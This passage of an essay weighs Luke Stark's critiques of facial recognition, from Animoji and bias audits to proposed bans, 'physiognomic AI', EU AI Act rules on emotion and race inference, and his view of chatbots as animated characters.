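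They also examined 761 images from the two training collections. Only 4% showed people with the darkest skin, which may help explain the errors. About 41% looked posed, although both collections are supposed to contain natural expressions. The labels may also be biased, because people tend to judge the expressions of other racial groups more negatively, and in schools they are more likely to see anger in Black children than in white children.

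The audit relies on annotators' guesses about race, which is the kind of classification Stark objects to. Khan and Stinson could not have compared the groups without those guesses. Racial labels, like the Book of Negroes, can be useful to the people they describe as well as to those who want to sort them.

These findings are not about Animoji, which do not label emotions. The two programs worked from photographs, which show skin colour, whereas ARKit's 52 movement values do not include it. A developer could train an emotion program on those values alone, using labels from annotators who tended to see anger in neutral Black faces. Such a program could not learn to treat Black users differently, because its data would not show which users were Black. It would apply the annotators' mistake to everyone whose face moved in the same way. It could still treat people unequally if the tracker measured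 some people's faces less accurately.

An app that keeps the user's picture alongside the movement values loses this protection. Identifying the user could also help, since some people's mouths turn down at rest and a program that accounted for this would be less likely to label them sad. That correction requires a record of the person's resting face, which ARKit already estimates, but it doesn't require a racial category. Khan and Stinson recommend that developers treat expressions as signals people send on purpose, and use the technology for communication rather than security. Sending an Animoji to a friend is close to the use they recommend.

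## From Animoji to a ban on facial recognition

Khan and Stinson would keep the technology and steer it toward communication, while Stark came to want almost none of it. In the 2018 abstract, Stark wrote only of a "potential" for racializing logics. Six months later, in the 2019 essay, Stark called the flaws of facial recognition "insurmountable" and compared the technology to plutonium, which has a few specialised uses, such as powering instruments on space probes, but is otherwise too dangerous to have around.

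The essay contains no new evidence about Animoji. Stark says the earlier article explains why facial recognition would be troublesome "at the conceptual and technical levels" even if every problem with its use were solved. The essay adds a policy, a ban on facial recognition. Much of the case for it comes from Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, who had called for a total ban in August 2018. They argued that people cannot easily hide or change their faces, that databases such as driving-licence records already match faces to names, and that video cameras are cheap and widespread. These are good reasons to worry about a street camera that can identify passers-by, but they have little bearing on software that animates a panda without identifying the user. Stark therefore needs his own claim, that quantifying faces racializes people, to extend the ban to avatars.

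### Weighing harm against benefit

Stark considers the case against police use of facial recognition obvious. He compares such use to demolishing an ordinary office building with a tactical nuclear weapon, and cites reports by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Georgetown University on the dangers to civil liberties and the potential for racial discrimination. He does not estimate what the police would lose under a ban. *The “plutonium of AI”* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2019) notes that others see legitimate uses, such as finding a missing child, and want regulation without a ban. A full assessment would have to consider both the children found and the people wrongly stopped.

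In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to forbid its police and other agencies to use facial recognition. That ban is much narrower than Stark's, since San Franciscans can still unlock their phones with their faces. The same month, Daniel Therrien, then Canada's privacy commissioner, said he preferred banning particular uses of facial recognition to banning it altogether, because some uses, even in law enforcement, might serve the public good (openparliament.ca, 2019). In April 2022 the psychologist Rob Jenkins described facial recognition as a tool that people can use to help or harm others (openparliament.ca, 2022).

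Stark had already answered this objection by comparing facial recognition to plutonium. He writes that plutonium is toxic because of its structure and that facial recognition is socially toxic because of what its algorithms do, whatever their designers intend. The analogy illustrates his claim vividly but gives no reason to believe it. Plutonium irradiates anyone who handles it, and a physicist can measure the dose, but nobody has a comparable measure of the racial harm in a face match before anyone acts on it.

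For identity checks, Stark borrows the researcher Sebastian Benthall's rule that nobody should build a machine-learning system for a class of decisions if a better system without machine learning already exists. Stark compares using facial recognition where other methods would do to heating homes with plutonium. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a passcode is better than Face ID, since a thief can watch somebody type a passcode.

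Unlocking a phone also differs from searching a crowd, because the phone makes one comparison and the search makes a great many. Suppose, for illustration, that a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. A thief who looks into a stolen phone has a one-in-100,000 chance of unlocking it. If the police compare a suspect's picture with 500,000 stored faces, the same system returns five wrong people on average. The phone's owner has also chosen to enrol and can go back to a passcode, but people whom the police film in the street have neither choice.

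Stark would reply that even a system that mapped every face perfectly would remain "irredeemably discriminatory". This reply is no stronger than the general argument about measurement, which is weakest when no institution ranks people or makes decisions about them.

Stark allows an exception that makes his position harder to defend. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had suggested that facial recognition could help visually impaired people. Stark, who worked for Microsoft's research arm at the time and disclosed it, accepts that the US Food and Drug Administration might regulate such devices, much as governments allow tightly controlled medical uses of plutonium. If measuring a face always does harm, these devices do harm too, and Stark must think their benefit can outweigh it. The benefits of other uses might then outweigh the harm. He would have to show that they don't for each use,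 which is close to what Therrien proposed.

### Play as a loss leader

Stark calls Animoji and similar products "facial privacy loss leaders". A loss leader is something a shop sells below cost, such as milk, to bring in customers who will then buy other things. Stark uses the term because these products accustom people to cute and seemingly harmless uses of facial recognition. He even calls them "racialized surveillance disguised as animation". The media scholar Jill Walker Rettberg makes a similar point in *Snapchat Research Stories* (2019), where she writes that Snapchat's selfie filters "made biometrics fun".

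This argument is Stark's best reply to people who think a panda Animoji is harmless, because it doesn't require the panda to harm anyone. It is also a prediction that researchers could test, for instance by checking whether people who start using face filters become more willing to accept face scans at airports. Stark offers no such evidence. Public resistance to facial recognition grew while these products spread. San Francisco passed its ban 18 months after the iPhone X went on sale, and Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its facial recognition system. Stark doubted that Facebook's decision was as important as it looked, according to TWIML AI's *Facebook Abandons Facial Recognition. Should Everyone Else Follow Suit?* (2021). The growth in resistance doesn't refute his argument, since it might have been faster without the filters.

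His examples of racism in playful apps are much stronger. In 2016 Snapchat offered a filter that gave users the face of the Jamaican singer Bob Marley, which many commentators called "digital blackface". In 2017 the photo-editing app FaceApp released a "Hot" filter that lightened people's skin and smoothed their features to look white. FaceApp later added filters labelled "Asian, Black, Caucasian and Indian", but withdrew them after an outcry.

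These filters caused harm in different ways. Snapchat's designers turned a Black man's face into a costume, which they could also have done with a cardboard mask. The "Hot" filter built a white standard of beauty into the software, so it comes closest to what Browne means by prototypical whiteness. The racial filters presented race as a set of looks that anyone could put on. The app didn't need to identify the user's own race in any of these cases, and the offence came from the images it produced. A better-designed filter could track the same face without producing such images. The examples therefore support scrutinising what designers draw more than they support banning the measurement of faces.

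Apple's stated handling of face data does not support Stark's claim that Animoji improve facial recognition, and there is also a technical reason to doubt it. Developers usually train a recognition system on many pictures of each person, so that it learns which differences between faces are constant and which are temporary. Movement values mostly record the temporary ones. Even a company that collected millions of these values would learn little about telling people apart, and the clip a friend receives shows only an animated character, such as a panda.

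In 2021, two years after the plutonium essay, Stark asked for less. *Facial Recognition & Canadian Youth*, an essay about schools, policing and social media apps, urges young Canadians to campaign for immediate bans or moratoria on facial recognition in schools and public institutions, and for stronger biometric privacy laws. Therrien could largely have accepted these demands.

### Physiognomic AI

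Some critics thought a ban on facial recognition would do too little. In January 2020 the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that people who concentrate on one method of identification misunderstand modern surveillance (excerpted in Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier*). A city that bans facial recognition might still let companies analyse how people walk or speak.

In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) propose a category broad enough to include those methods. Physiognomy is the practice of judging people's character from their appearance. Stark and Hutson define physiognomic AI as the use of software to infer or rank things such as people's body composition, legally protected status (race, for example), character, capabilities or future prospects from their physical or behavioural characteristics. Their examples include research papers that claim to detect criminality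 or sexual orientation from photographs, and the hiring company HireVue, which analysed applicants' faces until 2021. They also include emotion recognition, because it treats a facial movement as evidence of an inner state.

This definition is a better foundation than the plutonium essay's because it identifies a particular inference as the fault. Someone who measures a person's nose does nothing wrong until they conclude from it that the person is dishonest. Animoji are not physiognomic under this definition, since the software makes no inferences about the user.

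Stark and Hutson go beyond that limit. They write that physiognomic logics are "intrinsic to the technical mechanism of computer vision applied to humans", and they count facial recognition as a type of physiognomic AI, although matching two photographs implies nothing about anyone's character. They expect critics to accuse them of lumping benign technologies together with harmful ones, and reply that many common technologies rely on physiognomic principles without saying so. To apply that reply to Animoji, they would need to say which principle it relies on. Their definition is also too broad because it covers a program that estimates a patient's body fat from a medical scan, even if nobody thinks any worse of the patient.

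Their first recommendation is to abolish physiognomic AI, and the other three are ways to do so through American law. Lawmakers should declare it unfair and deceptive in itself. Under current federal law, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits, so regulators would have to challenge each product separately. States should also extend biometric privacy laws like Illinois's, which lets people sue companies over their biometric data and forbids companies to profit from it. Finally, lawmakers should ban physiognomic AI from public accommodations, such as hotels, restaurants and theatres.

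Stark and Hutson reject the milder remedies of consent notices, opt-outs and human review, because these shift the debate from whether to use the technology to how to use it. They argue that if a phrenologist with calipers were grading people's worth, giving the phrenologist a supervisor would not help. This argument is convincing for software that claims to read character, but less so for identity matching, where a match is either right or wrong and a careful reviewer can catch mistakes.

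They also answer three defences of the technology. The first is that more data would make it accurate. They reply that judging character from appearance is both unjust and impossible, and that collecting the data would require more surveillance. The second is that profits and innovation would be lost, to which they reply that phrenology was profitable too. The third is the hope that software could correct human prejudice. They reply that phrenologists also believed they were making justice more objective.

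The claim of impossibility needs more support than the moral one. For emotion, Stark and Hutson cite a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, which found that a smile alone does not reliably show happiness, nor a scowl anger. That is good evidence against software that looks only at faces, but it doesn't settle what a program might infer if it also followed the conversation. In an interview summarised in the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *It’s AI, Not a Personality Detector (Part 1)*, Stark acknowledged that people judge one another all the time, with very mixed results, but said that doing so is beyond AI. If he turned out to be wrong, he would have to rest his case on the injustice of such judgments.

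Stark and Hutson also dismiss uses that help disabled people, which is hard to reconcile with the exception in the 2019 essay. A device that identifies a blind person's friends as they walk in need not be physiognomic. It would be if it also reported that a friend looks annoyed, a feature some blind people might want.

### What European law covers

The European Union has gone further than most American lawmakers, though its AI Act mostly regulates inferences and uses and does not generally ban measuring faces. The Act prohibits systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race. Oddly, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify inferring ethnic origin as "high-risk", which means companies may do it if they meet extra requirements. One example is an airport camera system that sorts travellers partly by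 ethnic origin. Anyone who agrees with Stark that race is a social convention will wonder how software could infer ethnic origin from a face without also inferring race.

The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, apart from narrow medical and safety exceptions, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. Other uses, such as call centre software that detects anger in customers' voices, are legal but high-risk. This year the EU postponed the requirements for such systems until December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

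Animoji almost certainly fall outside the rules on emotion. The European Commission states in its list of examples that merely observing a smile is not emotion recognition, so a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. A video game that tracks players' faces to measure their excitement or frustration does qualify as emotion recognition. The imaginary developer who added a single rule, returning "happy" whenever the smile values averaged more than 0.5, would therefore be doing emotion recognition in the legal sense.

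The rules on race do not apply to Animoji either, because the software assigns nobody to a category. Even filters that do categorise facial features may be exempt. According to the European Commission's *Recital 16* page, a filter on a social network could count as an ancillary feature, meaning one that people cannot use without the main service. A Memoji editor that guessed the user's race from the camera to suggest a face would be less likely to qualify. The exemption also requires the categorising to be strictly necessary for technical reasons, and it isn't, since users can choose a skin tone from Apple's menu.

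This part of the Act would probably have allowed FaceApp's racial filters, since the user chose the category and the app only had to alter the picture. The law thus misses some of the clearest racism in Stark's examples. Other laws might still apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system the Act permits can be unlawful under the EU's data protection rules.

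### Chatbots as animated characters

Stark has since extended the idea of animation from pandas to chatbots. In 2024 he argued that ChatGPT is an animated character with many makers, including OpenAI's engineers, low-paid Kenyan content moderators and the unpaid writers of its training text, and that its users supply much of its personality by imagining it. This helps to explain why the journalist Kevin Roose was so unsettled in 2023 when a Microsoft chatbot declared its love for him. Stark also used the idea in 2024 to dismiss concern about artificial general intelligence, AI that would match or exceed people's general abilities, as "hypothetical and self-aggrandizing". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found it with the company's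 AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A computer checked every step, and the community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified the result the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof does not show that Claude is conscious, and Stark may well be right that chatbots only seem alive, but the proof's correctness does not depend on anyone imagining a mind behind it. Stark's idea helps to explain how people respond to chatbots, but it is a poor guide to what chatbots can do.
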